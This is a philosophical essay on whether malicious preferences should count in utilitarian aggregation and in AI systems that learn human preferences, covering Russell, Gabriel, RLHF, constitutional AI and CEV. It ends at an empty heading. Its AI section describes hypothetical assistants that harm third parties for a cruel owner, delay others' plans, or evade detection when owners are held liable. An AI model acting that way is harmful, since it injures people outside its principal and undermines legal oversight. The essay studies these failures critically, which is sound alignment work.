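Dworkin would exclude the wish because it is about what somebody else gets, whether it comes from hatred or from a sense of justice. It is less clear how he would treat the relief. Ng objects that a ban on external preferences could even make us ignore a mother's sorrow at her child's death.

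Ng would count the relief and ignore the wish. If officials told the father that the killer was in agony when the killer was fairly comfortable, the father would get all his relief and nobody would suffer. Oddly, Ng should prefer this to real punishment, apart from the usual dangers of lying. The father would presumably feel cheated if he found out.

Goodin would first have us ask why the father wants the killer to suffer. Perhaps he wants the killer to understand what he did, as many avengers seem to, or wants the court to show that his daughter's life mattered. Both wishes seem respectable, and we could satisfy them without making the killer suffer for its own sake.

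### Is exclusion ad hoc?

Utilitarians can seem to exclude cruel preferences just because counting them gives the wrong answer. In their introduction, Sen and Williams argue that Harsanyi's exclusion is a moral decision that no purely formal rule captures. Harsanyi presumably doesn't want to exclude every preference that gets in the way of someone else's, because then the desire to win a race or get a job wouldn't count. Excluding preferences that are hostile to other people's preferences would also exclude his own objection to envy, which is hostile to envious preferences.

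Harsanyi more or less admits the gap in a footnote. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we must respect only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for which ones are legitimate. Harsanyi says that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, doubts that utilitarians who think all satisfactions are the same kind of thing can consistently exclude any of them. If a unit of Sam's delight is just like a unit of anyone else's, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing. Riley's solution, based on John Stuart Mill, is to treat the satisfactions connected with justice as a higher kind that no amount of a lower kind can outweigh. The spectators' pleasure would then count for something, but it could not outweigh the victim's protection, however many spectators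 there were.

Dworkin's rule looks less ad hoc because it excludes friendly and hostile preferences alike. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the rule isn't about double counting. If a swimmer and her admirer both want a pool, each has one wish, and counting both wishes counts each person once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Still, Ng's example illustrates that counting such preferences would make how much Victor matters depend on how many people like or hate him. This is a good reason not to count them, but it is a moral reason about treating people as equals.

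I don't think excluding a sadist's loss is arbitrary just because the reason for excluding it is moral. Counting every loss also rests on a moral decision to give each person's welfare equal weight.

 

Cruel and innocent wishes are often mixed, and so hard to separate in practice. If Dennis wants to live on a street without members of Ruth's church, his wish is partly about his own surroundings and partly about them. Riley notes that Dworkin thought the two parts of such wishes could be impossible to separate, and rejected utilitarianism as unfair for that reason. Harsanyi agreed that they might be inseparable, but thought a utilitarian could still refuse to count choices that show an unfair bias against others.

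### What happens to generous preferences?

Dworkin's and Ng's rules exclude kind wishes for other people along with cruel ones. A child's welfare already counts in full, so ignoring her parents' bare wish for her to be happy takes nothing away from her. If we counted that wish too, an orphan would matter less than a child with a large family.

But it has a drawback. Suppose a woman wins a holiday and asks the organisers to give the money to a hospital instead. If the holiday would do her slightly more good than the money would do the patients, a theory that ignores her generosity implies that she should go on holiday. We could reply that she is free to give away her own prize, even if doing so produces less good overall. That seems right, but it relies on a right to decide, which Goodin hoped to do without for as long as possible.

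Excluding only malice, as Harsanyi first proposed, avoids this problem because the woman's wish counts and Sam's doesn't. But popular people then matter more than unpopular ones, even though being hated doesn't make anyone matter less.

### Harsanyi's theorem and unanimous sadists

Exclusion also threatens Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding up utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the argument with two people, Ann and Bob. A simplified version uses two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them a treat and tails gives neither anything. In the second, heads gives only Ann a treat and tails gives only Bob one. Each person has an even chance of a treat in either toss, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. If a gamble is worth the average of its possible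 outcomes, and nobody getting a treat is worth 0, then the value of both getting treats must be the sum of the values of Ann alone getting one and Bob alone getting one.

Harsanyi's original Pareto principle is about what people prefer. The two sadists described earlier would each rather both be in agony than both be comfortable, but if we exclude their malice, comfort ranks higher. Harsanyi therefore seems to rely on unanimous preferences to show that we should add up people's utilities, and then to override such preferences when he decides which ones count towards those utilities.

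Harsanyi could remove the malice from people's preferences before applying the theorem. This works mathematically if the remaining preferences are still consistent, but Sen and Williams point out that this is hard to guarantee. Harsanyi measures how much people want things by the risks they would take to get them. If Sam would risk his savings for a small chance of ruining Victor, that choice reflects all his preferences together, including the malice, so we can't tell from it what risks he would take without the malice.

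Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a better reply. Following the philosopher John Broome, they restate the principle in terms of what is good for people. If agony is bad for both sadists even though they prefer it, there is no unanimity to override. But how far this reply works depends on the theory of welfare. If Sam's delight is good for him, it counts in the sum again, and so does the crowd's.

### Carlsmith on pure preference utilitarianism

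Some people are drawn to satisfying everyone's preferences because they don't want to impose their own values on anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this motive seriously in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.) He thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what others want, even when their values are strange. But he argues that the pure version of this view, that only preferences matter, fails because of sadists.

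In his example, a vast number of sadists scattered across the universe want somebody to suffer in a patch of desert, though none of them will ever find out whether anyone does. If there are enough of them and they want it enough, a pure preference utilitarian has to arrange the suffering. In a second case, a vast number of people want the desert covered in paperclips and one conservationist wants it left alone. Most of us think the two cases are very different, but they look the same if all we know is who prefers what and how strongly.

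We could ignore sadists' wishes, but we would then be using our own values to decide whose wishes deserve respect, which the view was supposed to avoid. Carlsmith accepts this. He would let peaceful AIs make paperclips in their own backyards but wouldn't let sadists use theirs as torture chambers, and he doesn't claim that this is neutral. Anyone else who excludes malicious wishes should probably also admit that they aren't being neutral.

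### Rawls and Scanlon on losses without a claim

When the police return a stolen car, nobody subtracts the thief's disappointment from the owner's relief. John Rawls treated sadistic pleasure in roughly the same way in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that principles of justice come first and limit which satisfactions have value. Someone who enjoys seeing others with less freedom has no claim to that enjoyment, because it requires breaking principles he would have agreed to in a fair situation.

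For Rawls, people choose principles fairly when they don't know who they will be. Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know either, but she assumes an equal chance of being anyone and takes on that person's tastes. In the crowd example, she has 1,001 chances in 1,002 of being a spectator who gains 1 unit, and one chance of being the victim, who loses 1,000. On average she gains about a thousandth of a unit, so she should accept the torture unless we first exclude the spectators' cruel tastes. Rawls's choosers would refuse, because they don't know the odds and won't gamble with their basic liberties.

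Hare complained that Rawls's set-up is so similar to his own that it would lead to utilitarianism if Rawls did not rely so freely on intuitions. The complaint has some merit, since Rawls did adjust his fair situation to fit our firmest convictions about justice. But the conviction that nobody may torture Victor for fun seems at least as secure as anything Hare builds on.

T. M. Scanlon offers another argument against letting many sadists outweigh one victim. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. We test a principle by comparing individual objections to it, without adding them up. In his example, Jones is trapped in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue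 him at once, however many millions are watching. If innocent football fans can't combine their small losses to outweigh Jones's pain, sadists can't combine theirs to outweigh Victor's.

This doesn't settle cases where a single sadist would lose more than his victim. Sam, for example, might be devastated if he couldn't give Victor a mild electric shock. Scanlon can reply that we should judge principles by the reasons people generally have in such positions, rather than by how strongly one person feels. People generally have good reason to want control over what others do to their bodies, and no comparable reason to want control over someone else's body. Critics think this argument depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable". Scanlon accepted that deciding this takes moral judgement, so his test will persuade few people who don't already think Victor's objection is better.

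### Is a sadist owed a justification?

On Scanlon's view, we owe Sam, like everyone else, a justification he couldn't reasonably reject, though he may reject it anyway. We could tell him that the rule protecting Victor also protects him. A consistent fanatic might answer that he would deserve torture too if he were a heretic. But he can give up only his own protection, not Victor's.

Sam's unhappiness may still matter in other ways. Suppose two ways to protect Victor are equally safe, but only one would leave Sam miserable for years. Choosing that one seems cruel. So we can care about Sam's distress, and offer him help with it, without treating it as a reason to leave Victor in danger.

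Retributivists are harder to set aside because they think justice requires wrongdoers to suffer, and they don't usually want this for their own benefit. Rawls's argument applies to satisfactions that violate justice, and the murdered girl's father will say that his satisfaction doesn't. We can't answer him by calling his wish antisocial, since he could say the same about letting the killer off. We have to ask whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Scanlon thought the view that their suffering makes things morally better was indefensible, but many philosophers disagree.

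However, the father's wish adds little to the case for making the killer suffer, whether or not he deserves it. If he does, he would deserve it just as much if his victim had no family and nobody were angry. If he doesn't, the father wants something unjust, however strongly he wants it. Most retributivists think that punishment should fit the crime, so they have their own reasons to reject the wishes of people who told researchers they would create an everlasting hell.

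## What does an AI that learns human preferences do with cruel ones?

An AI built to satisfy people's preferences must somehow handle Sam's wish for Victor to suffer, even if its developers never thought about people like Sam. Stuart Russell discusses this problem at length. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what people want and learn about it mainly from what people do. He later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that such technology must respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are", which, taken literally, includes Sam's.

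Learning about Sam's cruelty wouldn't make the machine cruel. Russell compares it to a robot in a vegetarian household, which learns to cook without meat but has no food preferences of its own. If the neighbours borrow the robot, it will cook meat for them. But a machine that serves Sam could still act on his cruel preferences without sharing them.

### A robot with one owner

Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that takes account only of what its owner, Harriet, wants. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting, Robbie gets her out of the meeting by delaying the other person's plane. If Harriet were a sadist, Robbie would look for ways to hurt people for her pleasure, and would then report back so that she could enjoy them. (If she wanted the suffering for its own sake and didn't care about enjoying it, Robbie could skip the report.)

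Russell thinks making Harriet legally responsible for whatever Robbie does would only give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. New laws wouldn't help much either, because a capable machine would keep finding harmful actions that the law didn't forbid.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) makes the more general point that an AI aligned with one party takes others into account only as far as that party is altruistic. Sam's altruism towards Victor is negative, so an AI that served only Sam would hurt Victor whenever it could do so with little loss to Sam's other goals.

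### Adding Sam's preferences to Victor's

The obvious alternative is an AI that serves both men. Let v be Victor's own well-being and s be Sam's, not counting how either feels about the other. Each man's utility is a number for how well things go by his preferences. Suppose Victor doesn't care about Sam either way, so his utility is v. Sam's utility is s + C·v, where C is how much he cares about Victor, which Russell calls a caring factor. C is positive if Sam is a friend, zero if he is indifferent and negative if he is a sadist.

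An AI that maximises the sum of their utilities maximises

s + (1 + C)·v.

If C is −0.5, Victor's well-being counts half as much as Sam's, as in Ng's example. Suppose the AI has one dose of a painkiller, which would raise Victor's well-being by 10 or Sam's by 6. An AI that counted both men equally would give it to Victor. With C at −0.5, Victor's gain of 10 counts as only 5, so the AI gives the dose to Sam.

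At C = −1, the AI gives no weight to Victor's well-being. At C = −2, it maximises s − v. Each unit of well-being Victor loses then lowers his utility by 1 and raises Sam's by 2, so the AI hurts Victor even if this does nothing for Sam's health, comfort or wealth.

With more people, the AI adds up everyone's caring factors towards Victor. Someone with a C of −0.001 barely dislikes him, and would give up one unit of their own well-being only if Victor lost more than a thousand. But a thousand such people reduce Victor's weight to zero, and two thousand have the same effect as one Sam with a C of −2. People who love Victor raise the total. He is safe from the AI only while the total is above −1.

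Giving owners extra weight makes this worse. Russell describes an impartial robot, Robbie, that leaves Harriet without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he concludes that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet. Suppose Sam's AI counts his utility three times and Victor's once. It then maximises 3s + (1 + 3C)·v, so if Sam's dislike of Victor makes C −0.5, Victor's weight is −0.5. Without the extra loyalty, the same dislike would only halve Victor's weight to 0.5.

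### Setting negative caring factors to zero

Russell's remedy comes from Harsanyi, who would leave malicious preferences out of the sum. In the formula, this means replacing any negative C with zero. The AI then maximises s + v, so it gives Victor the painkiller.

At one point Russell writes of giving such preferences "little or no weight", but even a small weight is too much when many people share them. If the AI counts malice at a tenth of its strength, Sam's C of −2 becomes −0.2. One Sam is then fairly harmless, but five Sams cancel the weight the AI gives to Victor's well-being, and a sixth makes that weight negative.

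The remedy also leaves positive caring factors unchanged, which can put kind people at a disadvantage. Suppose Victor is forgiving and cares about Sam with a factor of 0.5. After the AI sets Sam's malice to zero, it maximises 1.5s + v, so Sam counts for more than Victor because Victor is kinder. Russell discusses a similar case, in which kind Bob ends up with less than selfish Alice. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the result in this simple model, and asks us to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. This reply is persuasive for a daughter, but much less so for Sam, who wants Victor to be in agony.

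### Telling malice from envy and justice

An AI has to recognise malice before it can ignore it. Russell thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism and have nearly the same effect. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs offered sympathy, the farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

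Russell gives a simplified formula that shows why envy is hard to detect. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5. She also loses 0.3 for every unit by which he is better off than her (envy) and gains 0.2 for every unit by which she is better off than him (pride). If a is Alice's well-being and b is Bob's, her utility is

a + 0.5b − 0.3(b − a) + 0.2(a − b) = 1.5a.

Bob has dropped out of the calculation, so Alice makes exactly the same choices as someone who feels no envy or pride and doesn't care about Bob at all. To ignore Alice's envy and pride, an AI would have to treat the two people differently, because Alice's underlying caring factor is 0.5 and the other person's is zero. But it couldn't tell them apart from their choices.

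It's also unclear how much envy and pride an AI should ignore. Much of what people want, such as an Olympic medal or a house in the best street, has value partly because others don't have it. Russell worries that some pride may be essential to self-esteem.

He is less hesitant about revenge. He accepts that it helps keep people in line, but thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Such a policy would weigh the harm to the offender against the benefit to everyone else, and the murdered girl's father would still not get what he wanted.

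Suppose a man always votes for longer prison sentences. He may want fewer burglaries, or he may want burglars to suffer. We could find out by offering him a painless substitute that prevented just as many burglaries, but elections don't offer that choice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face. An AI could ask the man, but once people knew that it ignored malice, malicious people would have a good reason to hide their motive and say they were worried about burglary.

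Single acts are even harder to interpret. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet loses her temper and slaps ten-year-old Alice. Robbie should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than a wish for Alice to suffer, which requires a good model of human emotions. A deeper problem is that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people consistently act against their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites this result from Armstrong and Mindermann. A man who torments his wife might want her to suffer, or he might want her to be happy and consistently act against that wish. We dismiss the second explanation because of what we already assume about people, and an AI would need similar assumptions to infer his preferences from his behaviour.

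### Learning from ratings

Developers often train chatbots more indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

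Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness, rather than what the raters want for themselves. So nobody asks Sam whether Victor should suffer, and his hatred of Victor makes no difference when he compares two soup recipes. It matters when he rates a joke about people like Victor, or advice on getting even with an ex-wife. One cruel rater has little influence on the result, but the reward model will learn any cruelty that most raters tolerate.

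The mathematics can hide the minority's objections. In the standard model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its utility. Leaving out a scaling factor, the chance that a rater prefers answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If 80 per cent of choices favour answer A, which contains a joke, the model scores A about 1.4 points higher than the alternative, since ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4. Every rater may have preferred the joke but sometimes picked the other answer by mistake. Or 80 per cent may always have liked the joke while the other 20 per cent, who were its target, always hated it. A single score for each answer can't distinguish these cases, so the chatbot learns to tell the joke in both.

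Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most raters don't notice what is wrong with sexually demeaning images or antisemitic tropes, an AI trained on their ratings will almost certainly do harm. This can happen even if none of the raters wants anyone to suffer, and it may be as bad for the people harmed as if most raters enjoyed their suffering.

One solution they suggest is to choose raters from the groups most likely to be harmed, who also tend to know more about the harm. This seems sensible. Another is to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This would protect Victor in most cases, but it has the same weakness as giving everyone a veto. A fanatic may object more strongly to an answer that treats heretics kindly than any heretic objects to an answer that insults them, so somebody still has to decide which objections are about harm.

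Macé and colleagues suggest a more direct precaution, which is to filter out human feedback that might make an AI spiteful. They also recommend not selecting AIs for how well they do relative to others in shared tasks, because an AI can come out ahead by making the others do worse. Filtering should be easier than working out Sam's motives, since the developer only has to recognise a spiteful answer, not work out why a rater liked it.

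### Six things an AI could aim at

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compares six possible targets for alignment. The table shows how each would apply to Dennis and Ruth if the AI served only Dennis.

| Target | What the AI does | What this means for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Dennis literally says | It hurts her if he tells it to |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | It hurts her in the way he had in mind |
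| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | It may hurt her before he asks |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and well informed | It hurts her if his wish survives the facts |
| Interests | What is objectively good for him | It hurts her only if that would benefit him |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society sees it | It hurts her if those moral beliefs demand it |

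The first three rows differ mainly in how well the AI understands Dennis, and understanding him better doesn't make Ruth any safer. Gabriel notes that some preferences are malicious and that moving to informed preferences does little to solve this problem. He cites David Hume's view that someone can have all the facts, reason perfectly about how to get what they want, and still want to harm others.

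An AI that looked after everyone's interests would be less likely to hurt Ruth, because her interests would count too. Gabriel still thinks looking after interests isn't enough. Punishing an innocent person might prevent a riot and so be in a society's interest, but it could still be wrong.

He therefore prefers values, meaning moral principles that can combine a user's wishes with limits on what the AI may do for that user. One candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a rough version for AI, in which people could use AI however they liked as long as they didn't use it to harm others. Dennis might complain that Ruth's happiness harms him, so the principle protects her only if "harm" includes what the AI does to her but not how he feels about her.

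Gabriel expects alignment with a community's moral beliefs to prevent malicious behaviour in many cases. This is plausible for someone like Sam, whose neighbours think torture is wrong. But retributive preferences often come from moral beliefs. If Dennis's society thinks that members of Ruth's church deserve to suffer, an AI aligned with that society's moral beliefs could treat her worse than one aligned with its members' everyday preferences, since many of them might dislike seeing her hurt. Gabriel himself wants to find principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, which avoids relying on one society's beliefs.

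### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should follow norms suited to its job rather than treat preferences as its target, much as we expect doctors and lawyers to follow the norms of their professions. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should help its user and respect other people. If an angry user wished someone harm, the assistant might try to talk them out of it, and if the user asked it to harm someone directly, it might refuse.

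They want the people affected by each kind of AI to negotiate these norms. The main advantage is that nobody has to measure Sam's delight against Victor's pain. Most people, including many who would like to see a particular enemy suffer, would accept a rule that no assistant may help its user torture anyone, because the rule protects them too. Agreeing on such a rule should be much easier than agreeing on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

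If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, or letting each group run its own AI where this hardly affects anyone else. Neither works well for someone like Cederborg's Bob, who might reject the norms in any negotiation and cares about what other people's AIs do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could call his rejection unreasonable, but they would face the same objection that Scanlon faces.

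The outcome also depends on who takes part in the negotiation. A majority and a powerful minority could agree on norms that suit them both but are terrible for a third group without the power to object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want negotiations to take place under fair conditions, which would prevent this if someone could enforce them.

### Aspirations and a floor of standards

Kazeev and Phan (2026) similarly worry that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue that developers should stop aligning AI with aggregated preferences and instead hold it to a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how the AI may pursue it. Above that floor, an AI can adapt to local customs and reasonable disagreements about values.

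Kazeev and Phan support this with evidence that many widespread values are harmful. UNICEF estimated in 2014 that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month. Only about 30 per cent of adults said that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. If these figures are right, many parents hit children without believing they have to, and an AI that learned from their behaviour would learn something worse than what they believe. They also cite majority support in several countries for the death penalty for leaving Islam. Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI that did what each population wants would have to enforce such views where they are common.

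They argue that people generally aspire to better things than they choose in practice. People say they want honest answers, for example, but reward flattery. But people may sometimes aspire to more cruelty than they would choose in practice. A person might say in a survey that we should create hell, yet be unable to watch anyone suffer in it for ten minutes. An AI aligned with this person's stated aspiration would be far crueller than one that copied their behaviour.

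The more serious difficulty is that none of the floor's standards forbids cruelty. An AI could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful while it helped a government carry out a legal flogging. For competence, Kazeev and Phan say that "the metric is fixed by the user's goal", so a competent plan for Dennis would succeed in hurting Ruth. The law forbids most of the ways he could hurt her, but it doesn't protect everyone. Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions.

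Kazeev and Phan do say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those limits would then protect Ruth when the law doesn't, but they need a separate justification because they are hard to justify from the floor. Kazeev and Phan defend the floor's four standards as things we can check against something outside people's preferences, such as whether a claim is true. They count a disagreement about values as legitimate if no such check settles it and an AI could take either side without breaking the standards. Disagreement over whether heretics deserve to suffer seems to meet both conditions wherever the law allows the punishment.

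Adding a fifth standard against causing severe suffering would fix this. We can check fairly well whether someone is in pain, so the standard would have some basis in fact. But no measurement could show that the pain was undeserved, so Kazeev and Phan would have to defend this part of the floor as a moral commitment, which seems worth doing to protect Ruth.

### What a refusal settles

Developers can also write principles for an assistant instead of relying only on raters. In constitutional AI, a method Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and the developers then train it on the revisions. A principle against helping users hurt people can rule out a cruel answer even if most raters would have accepted it.

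For an ordinary assistant, refusing is largely enough. It can turn down Dennis's request without knowing whether he is malicious, envious or convinced that Ruth deserves it, and without a theory of welfare or a value for C. It can still help him with other things, such as his tax return. He may find another AI, or disguise what he wants as research for a novel, but these are familiar enforcement problems.

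An assistant that refuses every cruel request does nothing wrong, but it doesn't help Ruth if Dennis's cousin is already hurting her. A rule against harming third parties also leaves open who counts as one. It might cover all humans but no animals, or exclude people whom a court has condemned. A developer who can write such a rule can usually change it, too. Althaus warns that solving alignment won't necessarily lead to utopia, because some of the people whose values an AI might serve are malevolent or fanatical.

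An AI that shaped the whole future would have fewer chances to abstain. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback that is always available, since declining a request breaks none of their constraints. That works for an assistant asked to write a threatening letter. But suppose an AI runs a country's prisons, and most citizens want murderers to suffer more than deterrence requires. Even if it refuses to make prisoners suffer for the citizens' satisfaction, it still has to set the size of the cells, the quality of the food and the length of the sentences, and so decide how much weight, if any, to give the citizens' wish.

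## Would the wish to see others suffer survive full knowledge and reflection?

The citizens who want murderers to suffer might change their minds if they knew more. An AI that ran their prisons could go by what they would want after learning the facts and thinking them through, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition. CEV combines the extrapolated volitions of everyone alive. The AI might then have much less cruelty to deal with. The hope is that people want others to suffer mostly because they are ignorant, frightened or confused, and would stop if they weren't.

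### Three directions of extrapolation

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because she would have asked for it if she had seen inside the fridge. Here you extrapolate her wish by adding knowledge. Yudkowsky also extrapolates wishes by supposing that people have considered more arguments and that they understand themselves better, which includes having somewhat more self-control.

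Arbital also describes two hostile wishes that people could give up if they reflected or knew themselves better. One person wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long discussion of what revenge does to civilisations could change his mind. Another campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would see that he is very bitter towards people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign.

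Neither example quite fits a terminal preference for suffering. The talk about civilisations works on a man who cares about civilisation, but someone who wanted only the Capulets' pain could agree with all of it and still want them to suffer. The printout works because the campaigner thought his motives were kind. Sam could already know that he delights in Victor's pain, so reading a printout full of that delight might not change what he wants.

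Whether a cruel wish survives depends largely on why the person has it. Dennis wants Ruth to suffer because he believes she poisoned his dog, so learning that she didn't will probably end the wish, though perhaps not at once.

Sam has no false beliefs about Victor to correct, so his wish persists. Full knowledge would include knowing exactly what Victor's pain is like. That would horrify most people, but if Sam's pleasure depends on the pain being real, a clearer idea of it might make him want it more.

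Learning that a belief is false can also strengthen a wish that was based on it. Suppose a believer wants sinners in hell because he thinks God has decreed it, and then learns that there is no God. In the discussion of Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that he might still want hell because it had become his picture of a just world. In that case the discovery makes him more dangerous, because he used to leave the punishment to God and now knows that the wicked will escape unless somebody builds a hell for them. Another commenter pointed out that a believer with a superintelligence at his command would be something like a god himself, and wouldn't need another god to approve of hell if he approved of it.

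### The ideally coherent Caligula

If Sam knows everything about Victor and still wants him to suffer, Sam may be making some other kind of mistake. Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the ordinary facts right, his aims don't conflict, and he reasons perfectly about how to achieve them. The case raises the question of whether he has any reason to stop.

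Sharon Street argues in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, that a Caligula who values other people's suffering above everything else has most reason to torture people, if nothing in his other values or in the facts counts against it. She thinks that nothing is valuable independently of what somebody values, and that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts.

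Street accepts this conclusion but tries to make it less shocking. A real emperor, however cruel, would also want things like love, respect and safety, and those wishes could give him reasons against cruelty. A being with nothing to set against his wish for suffering would be more like an alien than like any cruel person we know, and everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him.

The title of her paper refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, though the man has made no factual mistake. Street replies that we should imagine him in more detail before judging him. As Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers a version in which the man's preferences change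 at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked a painful operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, which is stranger than simple irrationality.

The weakest part of Street's argument is its premise that a person's reasons depend only on that person's own values. If Caligula has a reason not to torture people, despite valuing torture, then the premise is false. So Street has to be more confident in her theory than most of us are that Caligula has such a reason. Calling him an alien doesn't remove this difficulty, because her theory also implies that any human who is coherent and cruel enough has no such reason.

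Christine Korsgaard argues that a coherent Caligula is impossible. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she agrees with Street that value isn't out there for us to find. When Caligula acts, he treats his aims as worth pursuing. On her view, they can be worth pursuing only because he, a being who can reflect and choose, has endorsed them. So he must value this capacity in himself, which she, following Immanuel Kant, calls his humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so Caligula can't treat his own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore Victor's. If he values anything, he is committed to valuing Victor's humanity too.

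The doubtful step is the one from Caligula valuing his own humanity to his having to value Victor's. Caligula can say that his choices give reasons only to him and Victor's only to Victor, just as each player in a chess game has a reason to win but no reason to help the other. Korsgaard answers that when someone begs us to stop hurting them, we can't hear their words as mere noise. But Caligula understands Victor perfectly and takes the begging as a sign that the torture is working.

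Parfit replies that Caligula misses a reason that exists whatever he wants. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argues that what agony is like gives us a reason to prevent it, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken, though not about any ordinary fact. He supports this with cases about a person's own pain. If reasons came only from what we want, a man who still didn't care about his own future agony after thinking it through would have no reason to avoid it, which Parfit finds incredible. And if the man's own agony gives him a reason regardless of what he wants, it is hard to see why Victor's agony shouldn't.

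This argument is weakest on how we could know about such reasons. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. In an earlier paper, Street argued that if moral truths exist independently of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. Parfit could say that evolution also gave us the ability to reason, which lets us discover mathematical truths that none of our ancestors needed. But Caligula reasons as well as anyone could, and he still doesn't discover these reasons.

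Parfit also thought that deep moral disagreement would be a serious problem for his view if it survived under ideal conditions, but he predicted that it mostly wouldn't survive. If a fifth of humanity agreed with Caligula after learning everything and hearing every argument, we would find it harder to dismiss them as blind to something everyone else can see than to dismiss Caligula alone.

The same dispute arises for an AI that extrapolates what Caligula would want if he knew everything. If the AI gives him only ordinary facts and valid arguments, he remains cruel. Its designers could stipulate that "knowing everything" includes knowing moral truths, and that people want what they know to be right, which would make him kind by definition. But then the AI would need to know the moral truths already, so it could not learn them by extrapolating Caligula.

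### Habryka on Putin

Philosophers can stipulate that Caligula is coherent, but the dispute on LessWrong in the spring of 2026 was about how many real people resemble him. Habryka, who runs the site, wrote his post quickly in April and said he hoped somebody would make a better case later. He asks us to imagine that Vladimir Putin has everything he wants, no longer needs to hold on to power, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. In this scenario, an AI then does what the wiser Putin would want.

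Habryka thinks the result would probably be a world full of flourishing people. It would be worse than if the AI had followed his own values, but much better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. But he expects that most animals and AI systems, given the same chance to reflect, would end up wanting very different things.

He argues that people usually overestimate how evil foreign leaders are, just as true-crime podcasts exaggerate criminals' depravity. Cruelty helps somewhat in rising to the top of an autocracy, but the competition is so hard that competence must matter more. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would make about one person in ten worse. In that case, Putin probably wouldn't want mass suffering after reflection unless at least a tenth of humanity would too.

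Dictators also do many of their worst deeds, such as crushing rivals and faking elections, to avoid being overthrown. A Putin whom nobody could overthrow would have no need to do these things. He may love being admired, but people can admire him without suffering. Habryka also doesn't expect much suffering as a by-product of other aims. For example, the best way to produce meat would be to grow muscle and fat without a cow that feels anything. If some suffering did turn out to be useful, a ruler who minded it even slightly would make the small sacrifice needed to avoid it.

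Habryka's argument about the remaining rulers, those who want suffering for its own sake, depends on the number of victims. A ruler with thousands of enemies could keep them all on Earth and torture them for ever. Habryka agrees that this would be very bad, but thinks the good in the rest of the universe would outweigh it. To make the future worse than nothing, the ruler would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of one enemy. Habryka thinks very few people would want this after reflection, and that anyone fanatical enough to want it would be unlikely to win and keep power.

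### Tyrants, copies of Bob and small selfish worlds

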